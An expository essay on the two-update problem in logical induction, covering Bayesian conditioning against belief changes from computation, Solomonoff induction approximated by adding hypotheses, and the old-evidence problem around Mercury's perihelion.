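# The two-update problem in logical induction: Bayesian conditioning and the belief changes that come from more computation

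## Two ways a reasoner's probabilities can change

The two-update problem in probability theory concerns reasoners with limited time to think. Such a reasoner changes its probabilities when it observes something new, and Bayes' theorem gives a rule for doing so. But it also changes them without observing anything, when it finishes a calculation, finds a proof or thinks of a hypothesis it had overlooked. In the mid-2010s, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant were looking for good ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They noticed that, in every method they came up with, learning a fact by Bayes' rule led to different probabilities than building the same fact into the method's calculations. They called this mismatch the two-update problem.

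*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the two sources of doubt with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, which they have not had time to work out. They can resolve the doubt about the coin, which is empirical uncertainty, only by looking at it. The doubt about pi is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, so they can resolve it by thinking alone.

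For empirical uncertainty the standard rule is conditioning. On learning E, the new probability of A becomes

P(A and E) / P(E).

If a fair die has landed out of sight, the probability of a six is 1/6. A reasoner who learns that the number is even divides 1/6 by 1/2, the probability of an even number, and gets 1/3. Conditioning on evidence E rules out every possibility in which E is false and scales up the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. A *second update* is a change in probabilities that is caused by computation and that conditioning the old probabilities does not produce.

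### Coherence and logical omniscience

To compare conditioning with a second update, one needs probabilities for sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A distribution P over such sentences is coherent if it respects logic in the following sense:

- P(A) = 1 for every tautology A, that is, every truth of pure logic.
- P(A) = 0 for every contradiction A.
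- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for any A and B.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, attributes an equivalent description of coherence to the logician Haim Gaifman. A model of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. A distribution that gives the axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when it comes from drawing one of their models at random, where P(A) is the chance that A is true in the model drawn.

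The conditions require a reasoner to be certain of every theorem. Suppose that A implies B. Then "A and not B" is a contradiction with probability 0, so P(A) = P(A and B). P(B) is P(A and B) plus P(B and not A), so it is at least P(A). Now let B be any theorem and let A be the conjunction of the axioms in its proof. The axioms have probability 1, so their conjunction does too, and so does B. This holds however long the proof is, and even if nobody has found it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out the strange consequence that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is in fact a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

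Most people would give each possible value of the 10^100th digit of pi a probability of about 1/10. Yuan points out that no coherent distribution over arithmetic can agree with them. The axioms settle the digit, so one value must have probability 1 and the other nine must have probability 0. A coherent reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. It can later accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent and condition on this, which rules out the models in which arithmetic is inconsistent.

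Conditioning on a theorem E does not change a coherent reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner already assigns P(E) = 1, so P(A and E) / P(E) equals P(A) for any statement A. A reasoner who learns something from a proof was therefore not coherent beforehand.

### Distributions that a program can only approach

Coherence could still serve as an ideal, but no program can compute outright a coherent distribution that gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. If a program could, one could go through all sentences of arithmetic in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, so that everything kept so far has positive probability together. The kept sentences would form a complete and consistent theory that includes the axioms, and the incompleteness theorems imply that no program can produce one.

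Demski and Garrabrant therefore asked for something weaker. A distribution is approximable if some program outputs guesses that converge to the right values, though the program need not indicate when they are close. The simplest case is whether a given computer program will ever halt. No general method can answer this, but one can run the program and guess "never halts", switching permanently to "halts" if it does. This guess is eventually right and stays right, whatever the program does, but an observer can't tell when that point has been reached. If the program is still running after a billion steps, the guess may be final or about to change.

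The same method works for theorems. A program searches for proofs, and at any time its probabilities are consistent with the logical relations it has found so far. The probabilities may rise and fall many times as the search continues, but in a successful construction they settle on a coherent distribution. Some distributions can't be approximated this way. Garrabrant and colleagues cite one with several attractive properties, proposed by Marcus Hutter and others in 2013, which Sawin and Demski showed has no computable approximation.

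### The two forms of the problem

Demski and Garrabrant studied rules that take any set of axioms T and give a coherent distribution P_T over all sentences, with probability 1 for each axiom in T. Such a rule can be called a logical prior. P_∅ is the distribution it gives when there are no axioms. There are two ways to account for T when assigning a probability to a sentence A. One can supply T at the start, which gives P_T(A), or build P_∅ and condition it on T, which gives P_∅(A | T). Demski first noticed that the two results differ for his own prior, which builds a theory from randomly chosen sentences, and then that they differ for the other proposals too.

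A toy rule shows how this can happen. It assigns truth values to two logically independent sentences, first X and then Y, by tossing a fair coin for each unless the axioms and any earlier toss already force the answer. With no axioms, all four combinations have probability 1/4. Conditioning on "X or Y" then eliminates the combination in which both are false and raises the other three to 1/3 each. If "X or Y" is instead an axiom from the start, X still gets a fair coin toss, but Y must be true whenever X is false, so the combination of false X and true Y has probability 1/2.

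| X | Y | No axioms | Conditioned on "X or Y" | "X or Y" as an axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on "X or Y" gives X and Y each a probability of 2/3, while adding it as an axiom gives X a probability of 1/2 and Y a probability of 3/4. Both distributions are coherent and make "X or Y" certain, but the two methods reassign the probability of the excluded combination, in which X and Y are both false, differently. Conditioning divides it among the remaining combinations in proportion to their probabilities. The coin-tossing rule moves all of it to the case where X is false and Y is true, because the toss for X takes place before the axiom has any effect.

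Demski also describes the problem with the axioms held fixed, by looking at an approximation while it runs. As the program finds proofs, it has to adjust its current probabilities to account for each one. Different priors did this differently, but the adjustment never looked like conditioning. The toy rule illustrates this too. Suppose X and Y are now complicated sentences and "X or Y" is a truth of logic whose proof the program has not yet found. Until it finds the proof, it tosses both coins freely and outputs 1/4 for each combination. Afterwards it repeats the tosses under the new constraint and outputs the last column of the table. Conditioning its old probabilities on "X or Y" would have given the second-to-last column instead.

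Demski thought that the mismatch over axioms and the mismatch over proofs were one problem. The toy rule offers a possible reason: a new axiom and a newly found proof enter the construction at the same point, as a constraint on which truth values it may assign. For a finite set of axioms T, we can define P_T(A) as P_∅(A | T), so that adding an axiom and conditioning on it agree by definition. This is harder for infinite sets, such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic, because the probability of ever longer conjunctions of axioms may shrink to zero, which would put zero in the denominator of the conditioning formula. The definition removes the mismatch over axioms but not the one over proofs, because a program still has to approximate P_∅, and it incorporates the proofs it finds along the way by a step that is not conditioning.

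This argument supports a common cause, and probably nothing stronger. The two mismatches cannot be strictly equivalent, because the redefined prior has one without the other. Whether P_T(A) equals P_∅(A | T) also depends only on the rule, while the handling of proofs depends on the program that approximates the rule, and two programs can approach the same distribution in different ways. Demski said only that the two mismatches seemed to be the same, and conceded that the version about proofs was harder to make exact.

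Part of the difficulty is that "conditioning on a proof" can mean conditioning on the sentence proved or on the fact that it is provable. Demski's follow-up, *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, conditions on provability, on the grounds that a reasoner who knows that another computer runs the same logic as its own theorem-prover should treat proofs from both in the same way.

In 2018 Demski stated the problem more broadly, without the choice between axioms and evidence. Any computable distribution over sentences gives probability zero to the event that the truth values of all its sentences are logically consistent, so one cannot condition on that event. A common scoring rule gives a larger penalty the lower the probability assigned to the truth. Demski argued that every computable distribution receives an infinite penalty under this rule on the question of what follows logically from what. One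 can do better by checking more sentences for consistency, and so one wants to improve a Bayesian distribution by a step that is not itself Bayesian.

Put this way, the problem also arises outside mathematics. Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that uses a weighted mixture of all programs, can be approximated but not computed. Someone who approximates it by adding programs to the mixture one at a time is in a similar position. A forum comment, *Why can't virtual evidence messages be part of the event space*, uses this point to argue against the claim that Bayes' rule is the best possible way to update. The claim holds only if all new information arrives as propositions that the reasoner comes to accept with certainty, but a reasoner can also improve the prior by thinking about it.

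### Where the problem came from

The problem is much older than its name. Garrabrant and colleagues trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who saw in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) that coherence requires omniscience and proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the time and effort that thinking takes. The same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested requiring P(A) to be no greater than P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This is sensible, but, as Garrabrant and colleagues object, it gives no guidance on what probabilities to hold before the proof is found, which is when a mathematician most needs them.

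The work on logical priors instead kept coherence, which Gaifman had formalised in 1964, as the target and looked for programs that approach it. Demski published his prior in 2012. Paul Christiano's 2014 report on non-omniscient reasoning, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, contained a puzzle that arises from the same mismatch between proofs found and facts observed. Demski's later forum posts on the two-update problem discuss that report. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits mainly Benja Fallenstein, another member of the group, with a proof that a modified version of Demski's prior is "uniformly coherent". This means, roughly, that the probabilities in its approximations come to fit provable relations between sentences, for instance that exactly one of three is true, before the approximations can determine whether each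 sentence is true.

Even with that result, adding a sentence to the axioms of the modified prior still differs from conditioning on it, according to Demski's third post, *The two update problem part 3*. The group also wanted probabilities that not only respect logical relations but follow statistical patterns, such as 10% for each possible value of an unknown digit of pi. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that they could get each property separately but found it difficult to get both at once. *Logical Induction* achieved both later in 2016, with probabilities that behave like prices in a betting market and become coherent only in the limit.

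## Approximating Solomonoff induction by adding hypotheses

The second update also occurs in ordinary prediction, where there is no theorem to prove. Suppose a reasoner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and must give a probability for each next bit. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that assumes very little about where the sequence comes from. It uses every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The method is uncomputable, but a reasoner can approximate it by adding programs one at a time. Each addition may change the reasoner's predictions, even without new data.

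### The mixture and its regret bound

A hypothesis here is a rule μ that gives each finite string of bits x a probability μ(x), the chance that the sequence begins with x. The empty string gets probability 1, and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1), since x must continue with either a 0 or a 1. The hypothesis "fair coin", for instance, gives every string of t bits the probability 2^−t. Take a list of hypotheses μ_1, μ_2, μ_3 and so on, with positive weights w(i) that add up to at most 1. Their mixture is

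ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μ_i(x).

The reasoner predicts the next bit by conditioning the mixture on the data x, so the probability of a 1 is ξ(x1) / ξ(x). This equals a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, where the weight of hypothesis i is proportional to w(i) μ_i(x), its prior weight times the probability it gave to x. A hypothesis that keeps predicting well therefore gains influence relative to the others.

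In Solomonoff induction the list contains all programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) roughly describes the weights in terms of random bits fed to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^−ℓ, so a string is probable if a short program prints it, or if many programs do.

The main attraction of a mixture is a guarantee that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states in terms of logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that occurs has a loss of −log p. With logarithms to base 2, a prediction of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero. Losses add up over the sequence, and the probabilities the mixture gives to successive bits multiply to ξ(x), so its total loss is −log ξ(x), or less if the weights add up to less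 than 1. Hypothesis i has a total loss of −log μ_i(x), and the mixture's regret relative to that hypothesis is the mixture's total loss minus this amount.

The proof of the bound takes one line. The sum that defines ξ(x) includes the term w(i) μ_i(x), and no term is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μ_i(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log ξ(x) − (−log μ_i(x)) ≤ −log w(i).

A hypothesis with weight 1/64 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 6 bits in total on any sequence, however long. This holds even if every hypothesis on the list is false. If one of them is true, the mixture's predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, as David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962.

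### Why no program can compute the full mixture

A hypothesis is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. A mixture of all computable hypotheses would predict any data almost as well as any computable predictor. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable predictor can do the same.

For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence D that p predicts badly. Each bit of D is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. But a program can produce D by running p and applying this rule, so some computable hypothesis predicts D perfectly. The regret of p relative to this hypothesis therefore grows without limit. As Neth points out, if p always assigns probability 1/2,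 D is an endless run of 0s.

Since the full mixture has bounded regret, it can't be computable. A program can list all programs, but it can't pick out the ones the mixture needs, which keep delivering probabilities forever, because no general method identifies the programs that get stuck. Suppose we settle for a shorter list that a program can write out and whose hypotheses all work, with weights such as 4^−i. The mixture is then computable, and Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence to which no hypothesis on the list gives positive probability.

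Around 1970, Leonid Levin found a way to keep the faulty programs on the list. Consider a program that reads random bits and prints output as it goes. If it may stop printing after x, the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. Levin worked with functions that may lose probability in this way, called semimeasures. To estimate the probability of x, one runs the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds up the probabilities of the inputs that have led it to print x, so the estimate can only rise. A program can list all semimeasures of this kind, and a mixture of them is also a semimeasure of this kind, so the class contains its own universal mixture, unlike the class of computable hypotheses.

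This makes ξ(x) approachable from below, but a prediction is the ratio ξ(x1) / ξ(x). Both parts of the ratio rise during the calculation, so the ratio may go up or down. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that no program can approach the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. If a program could, a second program could use it to write a sequence. The second program writes 1s until the first program's rising estimate that the next bit is a 1 passes 1/2, then writes a 0, and repeats. The estimate always passes 1/2 eventually, because the mixture's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as a run of 1s continues. Since a program writes this sequence, the mixture's predictions should converge on it too. But they can't, because the sequence has infinitely many 0s and the mixture gives a 1 more than even odds just before each of them.

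The predictions are therefore approximable and no better, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

### A new hypothesis without new data

The natural approximation runs the first n programs and predicts with the partial mixture ξ_n, which contains only the first n terms of the sum. When time allows, it adds program n + 1. The new program enters with its prior weight times the probability it gives to all the data so far, so it receives retroactive credit for data that arrived before it was run. The next section compares this policy with scoring a new hypothesis only on data that arrives after it is added.

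Suppose the data are 01010101. The reasoner has so far considered two hypotheses, "fair coin" with weight 1/4 and "1 with chance 3/4" with weight 1/16. It then adds "alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0" with weight 1/64.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of the data | Weight × probability | Share among two | Share among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/256 | 0.00098 | 92.7% | 5.9% |
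| 1 with chance 3/4 | 1/16 | 81/65,536 | 0.00008 | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 1/64 | 1 | 0.01563 | – | 93.7% |

With two hypotheses, the probability that the next bit is a 0 is 0.927 × 1/2 + 0.073 × 1/4, or about 0.48. With three it is 0.937 × 1 + 0.059 × 1/2 + 0.005 × 1/4, or about 0.97. Just by running another program, the reasoner has gone from slightly doubting that the next bit is a 0 to being nearly sure that it is.

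The new hypothesis plays the same role as a newly found proof in Demski's *The two update problem part 1*. The numbers are simple enough for a reader to check that conditioning could not have produced the change.

### Why conditioning cannot produce the change

Both of the original hypotheses treat each bit as an independent random draw, so the probability of n more alternating bits shrinks towards zero as n grows. The two-hypothesis mixture therefore gives probability 0 to the claim that the bits will keep alternating for ever, while the three-hypothesis mixture gives it about 0.94. Conditioning can never raise a probability from zero, because if P(A) = 0, then P(A and E) = 0 for any evidence E, and so P(A and E) / P(E) = 0.

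One might reply that the reasoner did learn something, but something that its old stock of propositions could not express. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, discusses a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell that covers this reply. Allow any number of extra propositions. A change from P to P′ can then count as conditioning on one of them exactly when some fixed number B satisfies

P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω)

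for every possibility ω. It is easy to see why such a limit must exist. Conditioning on a proposition that had probability q can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1/q.

The example exceeds every such limit. The two-hypothesis mixture gives ten more alternating bits a probability of about 0.0009, and adding "alternate" raises this to 0.94, roughly a thousandfold increase. For conditioning to produce this increase, the missing proposition would need an old probability of at most about one in a thousand. For twenty more bits the maximum would be about one in a million, and for the infinite sequence it would be zero, which rules out conditioning on it. The theorem is about finite or countable sets of possibilities, but this half of the argument doesn't need that restriction.

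The change in the next bit's probability would pass the test on its own, because the probability of a 0 only about doubles, from 0.48 to 0.97. One could invent a proposition with the right likelihoods and condition on it to produce that change. But the same proposition could not also account for the reasoner's new beliefs about all the later bits.

Huttegger concludes that a change which fails the test is, at least to a first approximation, not supported by any learning event and is therefore irrational. For finitely many possibilities, the test amounts to the rule that one should not expect to learn things that currently have probability zero. This rule is reasonable for someone whose probabilities already cover everything they consider possible. But a reasoner that has worked through only two of infinitely many programs has good reason to expect that a later program will allow something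 the first two exclude.

Reversing the change does amount to conditioning. If we condition the three-hypothesis mixture on "alternate" being false, the other two hypotheses keep their relative weights, 1,024 to 81, and the result is exactly the two-hypothesis mixture. So by adding "alternate", the reasoner in effect withdraws the assumption that no program beyond the first two is correct. It never had evidence for that assumption and made it only because it had not got further down the list.

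### The defence: better estimates of one fixed prior

This suggests a defence of the growing mixture. The reasoner has a single fixed prior, the full mixture ξ, and at each stage applies Bayes' law to its best approximation of ξ. On this view, 0.48 and 0.97 are two estimates of the same number, the probability that ξ gives to a 0 after 01010101. Moving from one to the other is no more incoherent than refining an estimate of pi from 3.1 to 3.14.

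Retroactive credit fits this defence well, because it gives "Alternate" the same influence it would have had if it had been there from the start. The reasoner gets 0.97 whether it runs the program before the first bit or after the eighth, so the order in which it thinks and observes doesn't matter. If it adjusted its probabilities arbitrarily, the order usually would matter.

The defence also requires the reasoner to endorse ξ as its prior, which affects how it should interpret the figure 0.48. If the rest of the list continues with the example's weights of 4^−i, the hypotheses after the first two have a total weight of 1/48, or about 0.021. The first two together contribute only about 0.001 once their weights are multiplied by the probability of the data. The full mixture's probability of a 0 could therefore be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.98, depending on what the remaining hypotheses predict.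 Adding "alternate" narrows the range to between 0.74 and 0.98.

The later figure of 0.97 lies inside the range that was open earlier, as the defence requires. But the earlier figure of 0.48 comes from treating all the unexamined hypotheses as if they did not exist. A reasoner that really endorsed ξ would have had no reason to treat the next bit as close to a coin toss, and should have said that it did not know yet. Reporting ranges would be more honest, but it does not solve the problem in general. At every stage, some programs on the list of all programs have printed nothing yet and might still print something. For some data the range never closes, because otherwise a program could compute the predictions of ξ, which Putnam's argument rules out.

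The reasoner actually computes and acts on ξ_n. An anonymous referee gave Neth the defender's reply, that the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting the reasoner's probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Neth accepts that this reply would work if a reasoner could adopt an uncomputable prior, but doubts that one can, because it seems plausible that anything physical can represent and act on only computable probabilities. Neth does not claim to settle the matter, which depends on the difficult question of what makes it true that someone has one prior and not another.

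Lopez-Wild takes a firmer position in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. If no computable agent can satisfy some part of Bayesian epistemology, that part is not a norm for real agents. They do nothing wrong by falling short of it, though satisfying it would not be wrong either. However, the framework sets aside limits of time and memory, and those limits separate the two-hypothesis reasoner from the three-hypothesis one, since both reasoners' mixtures are computable.

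One opponent Lopez-Wild discusses, the philosopher Jennifer Carr, defends the study of ideal reasoners. Carr argues that theories of limited rationality have to treat some failings, such as a small memory, as excusable and others, such as unreliable rules of thumb, as blameworthy, and that only convention separates the two groups. If Carr is right, ξ may be a legitimate standard even though nobody can meet it. That would only partly help the defender, because the standard determines which number the estimates should finally reach but not which program to run next or what to believe while the calculation is unfinished.

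An outside observer might still describe the reasoner as conditioning. Suppose it adds programs on a fixed schedule, with "alternate" due after the eighth bit. Sterkenburg notes that multiplying a predictor's successive next-bit probabilities gives a single distribution that yields the same predictions by conditioning. But this distribution is not ξ or any of the ξ_n, and the reasoner's own forecasts of longer sequences disagree with it. After eight bits, just before adding "alternate", the reasoner gives ten more alternations a probability of about one in a thousand, even though the scheduled addition will make it predict them confidently. Also, no single distribution can give both 0.48 and 0.97 as the probability of the same bit on the same data. A later section examines whether a bookmaker could make money from a reasoner that quotes both.

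In *The two update problem part 2*, Demski allows that perhaps neither adding an axiom nor improving an approximation should be a Bayesian update. He then tries to turn the handling of proofs into a Bayesian update, partly by using a Solomonoff distribution over the truth values of sentences.

### What holds at finite stages

The regret bound applies to a mixture that contains its hypotheses from the beginning. If the reasoner had started with all three, "alternate" would have had a 1/21 share of the total weight, and the mixture would have lost at most log 21, or about 4.4 bits, on an alternating sequence of any length. The growing mixture made its first eight predictions with only two hypotheses and lost 8.2 bits on them, already more than the 6 bits that −log w(i) allows for a weight of 1/64. If it had added "alternate" after a hundred predictions, it would have lost about a hundred bits.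 Retroactive credit gives the hypothesis the right influence on later predictions, but it cannot improve those already made.

More computation can also make the next prediction worse. Suppose the fourth program on the list prints 01010101 and then 1s forever, and has weight 1/256. It fits the data, so it enters with its full weight, and the probability of a 0 falls from 0.97 to 0.78. If the sequence alternates, the reasoner would have done better to stop at three hypotheses. The next 0 will eliminate the fourth program. Programs further down the list agree with the data for longer before they predict a wrong bit, but their small weights limit how much they can worsen the predictions.

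Putnam's argument also applies to a growing mixture. If the mixture grows on a computable schedule, it is a computable predictor, so some computable sequence D defeats it at every step. The reasoner eventually adds the obvious program for D, but that program has to work out the mixture's own prediction before it can do the opposite, so it always finishes too late for the mixture to use. No program can keep producing D fast enough, because if one did, the mixture would include its output in time and start to predict D correctly.

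The remaining guarantee is for fixed data. If the reasoner stops observing after 01010101 and computes forever, its estimates converge to the probability ξ assigns. In practice, though, it has to predict each bit before it arrives.

### Approximations that may never agree

There are infinitely many versions of ξ, but the defence treats it as a single target. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal machine. In most familiar languages, a program that prints only 0s is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. Neth observes that some languages reverse this order, and a reasoner who uses one of them may expect a 1 after seeing ten 0s.

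Supporters of Solomonoff induction usually answer that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so each version of the prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that their predictions converge, except in cases to which they give probability zero. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, supporters answer that one can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that these two answers do not work together.

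The convergence theorem requires that any event with positive probability under one distribution also has positive probability under the other. The uncomputable priors satisfy this, but their approximations need not. Let p and p′ be two computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, p gives probability zero to some computable sequence D. But p′ may give D positive probability, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that p′ itself then gives positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

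In the worked example, one such pair is a reasoner who stops at two hypotheses and another who stops at three. Suppose both see an endless alternating sequence. The first keeps treating each bit as roughly a coin toss, while the second becomes practically certain of every bit. They have the same weights and data, and differ only in when they stopped computing. Neth calls this kind of dependence on the method of approximation a subjective element in addition to the choice of language. It would remain even if everyone agreed on the best universal machine.

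One could admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that they would then all exclude some of the same computable sequences from the outset, but Solomonoff's method was meant to exclude none.

Two growing mixtures need not converge either, though a defender might expect them to because, unlike Neth's approximations, which are fixed distributions, each will eventually include the other's hypotheses. If both mixtures grow on computable schedules, both are computable predictors. If one allows its programs much more time, it can learn the sequence D that defeats the other, and the two will then disagree for ever.

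Neth concludes that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, which is weaker than saying that they usually diverge. Two sensible approximations may agree closely on most data that anyone will meet. As Neth says, the argument does not affect subjective Bayesians, because they never expected a universal prior and regard the choice of prior as a personal assumption about the world. But it weakens the claim that successive stages of computation all lead towards one objective answer.

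### Solomonoff induction as an ideal

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his method could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for prediction even though nobody can compute it. Sterkenburg accepts that approximations with more computing time come closer to the ideal in a clear sense, but doubts that the ideal offers much guidance.

One reason is that a reasoner has to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If it decides by a computable rule, the method it actually uses is computable and loses the universal guarantee. Otherwise, no computer can carry out the method. Sterkenburg rejects the idea that Levin's version is at least a good compromise. If a universal method must both find every computable pattern and be usable, then no universal method exists.

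Solomonoff induction is also too flexible an ideal to describe progress. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that, within a given time limit, runs only that method. The method then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction relative to that machine. Since every computable method qualifies, we learn nothing about a field of research from the claim that it is approaching the ideal.

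The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction does not specify which of its infinitely many versions to approximate, or which approximations will do better in the short run. The full mixture's only distinguishing property is that it converges on every computable pattern, and no computable approximation has this property. In Sterkenburg's view, the advice therefore amounts to little more than a recommendation to include as many hypotheses as possible.

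The guarantees come from giving every hypothesis some positive weight, as the proof of the regret bound shows. Supporters would also favour simple hypotheses, but one can write the same class of mixtures without referring to short programs and keep the same guarantees. A preference for short programs may still be wise, but it needs its own argument. Sterkenburg applies this criticism to recent work that uses Solomonoff induction to explain why neural networks generalise well from their training data, and recommends examining the assumptions built into each method instead.

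If Sterkenburg is right, the defender cannot justify the step from 0.48 to 0.97 merely by saying it brings the reasoner closer to ξ. A different universal machine could have given "alternate" a tiny weight, or put the program that switches to 1s ahead of it on the list, and the calculation would have followed that machine's version of ξ just as closely. The step looks reasonable because "alternate" is a simple hypothesis that fits all eight bits, while the other two together gave those bits a probability of only about 1 in 300. That reason depends on a judgement about which hypotheses deserve weight, and on giving a hypothesis credit for data the reasoner had already seen.

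## Mercury's orbit and credit for evidence already known

Physicists gave general relativity this kind of credit. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets explains most of this movement but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new field equations yield this remainder. Other physicists found the argument very persuasive, even though astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century.

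Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, used this case against the view that good scientists reason by conditioning. On that view, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). But by 1915 the anomaly was old news, so P(E) = 1, and therefore P(E | H) = 1 too. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = P(H).

If E is already certain, conditioning on it changes nothing, so it seems that old evidence can never support a new theory. Allowing for slight uncertainty about E hardly helps. If H implies E and P(E) is 0.99, conditioning on E raises the probability of H by only about one per cent of its value.

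A more promising reply is to use the probabilities from before anyone observed E. Glymour accepts that we do this with coin tosses. The mixture in the last section does it too, since it scores each program by the probability it gave to the bits in advance, even though the reasoner now knows the bits. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that Bayesian analysis never had a problem here and that Glymour misunderstood how it works. In one of its examples, we know that John won a lottery, but his win is still improbable under the theory that the lottery was fair.

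Glymour's difficulty is that Mercury's case has no clear "before". Urbain Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error until Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's figure by another method in 1912. Even if we pick a date, the earlier probability of E is a sum over all the theories that might be true:

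P(E) = P(T_1) P(E | T_1) + … + P(T_k) P(E | T_k) + P(none of these) P(E | none of these).

Nobody can calculate the last term, which covers theories that no one has thought of. Glymour sees no Bayesian reason for leaving it out, and warns that doing so could make the priors incoherent.

### Learning that the theory implies the evidence

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), thinks that earlier or imaginary probabilities may explain why we still call the anomaly good evidence, but not why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915. Garber argues that it rose because Einstein learned that year that H implies E. A coherent reasoner would have known this from the start, so Garber blames the puzzle on the demand for logical omniscience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) likewise lists Glymour's problem alongside the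 complaints of Good, Savage and Hacking.

Garber compares two ways of learning that H implies E. In the "evolving probability" model, the reasoner sets P(E | H) to 1 and then restores coherence as well as it can. This is a second update, and Garber objects that it leaves too much undetermined. If P(H) was 0.4 and P(H and E) was 0.3, the reasoner could lower P(H) to 0.3, raise P(H and E) to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The model also fails for Mercury, the case that prompted it. There P(E) = 1, so P(E | H) is already 1 and the discovery requires no change.

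Garber therefore prefers to condition on the sentence "H implies E". This sentence needs a probability between 0 and 1, which coherence seems to forbid. Garber's way out is to use a small language designed for the problem at hand and to treat "H implies E" as a sentence with no internal structure, like "it is raining". Coherence then requires certainty only about truths that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". To give "implies" some of its usual meaning, Garber adds the rule

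P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B"),

so that someone certain of A and of "A implies B" is also certain of B. Garber proves that a reasoner can obey this rule and still be uncertain about every sentence of the form "A implies B", except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

This allows the discovery to raise the probability of H, but does not ensure that it will. Suppose P(H) is 0.2, and the reasoner gives "H implies E" a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Conditioning on "H implies E" raises P(H) to 0.43. If we swap the two conditional probabilities, P(H) falls to 0.08. Garber's rule allows both, because when P(E) = 1 the two sides of the equation are equal whatever the other numbers are. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, thinks the basic strategy is sound, but complains that Garber says little about why learning the implication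 *should* make the theory more probable.

Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem and that ordinary Bayesianism already has a solution. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* finds newer versions by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson and by Jan Sprenger either unsound or under-motivated. In these versions, the theory must explain the evidence but need not strictly imply it.

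Even a successful version would not cover the reasoner with the alternating bits. That reasoner could see at once that "alternate" fits the data, but it had lacked the hypothesis itself. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) raise this point against Sprenger's solution, which assumes that the reasoner already has propositions for the theory, the evidence and the relation between them. They think one should first ask how a new theory is added to those propositions.

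### Making room for new theories

Their answer builds on Abner Shimony's 1970 idea of a catch-all hypothesis, which is just the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The catch-all corresponds to the last term in Glymour's sum.

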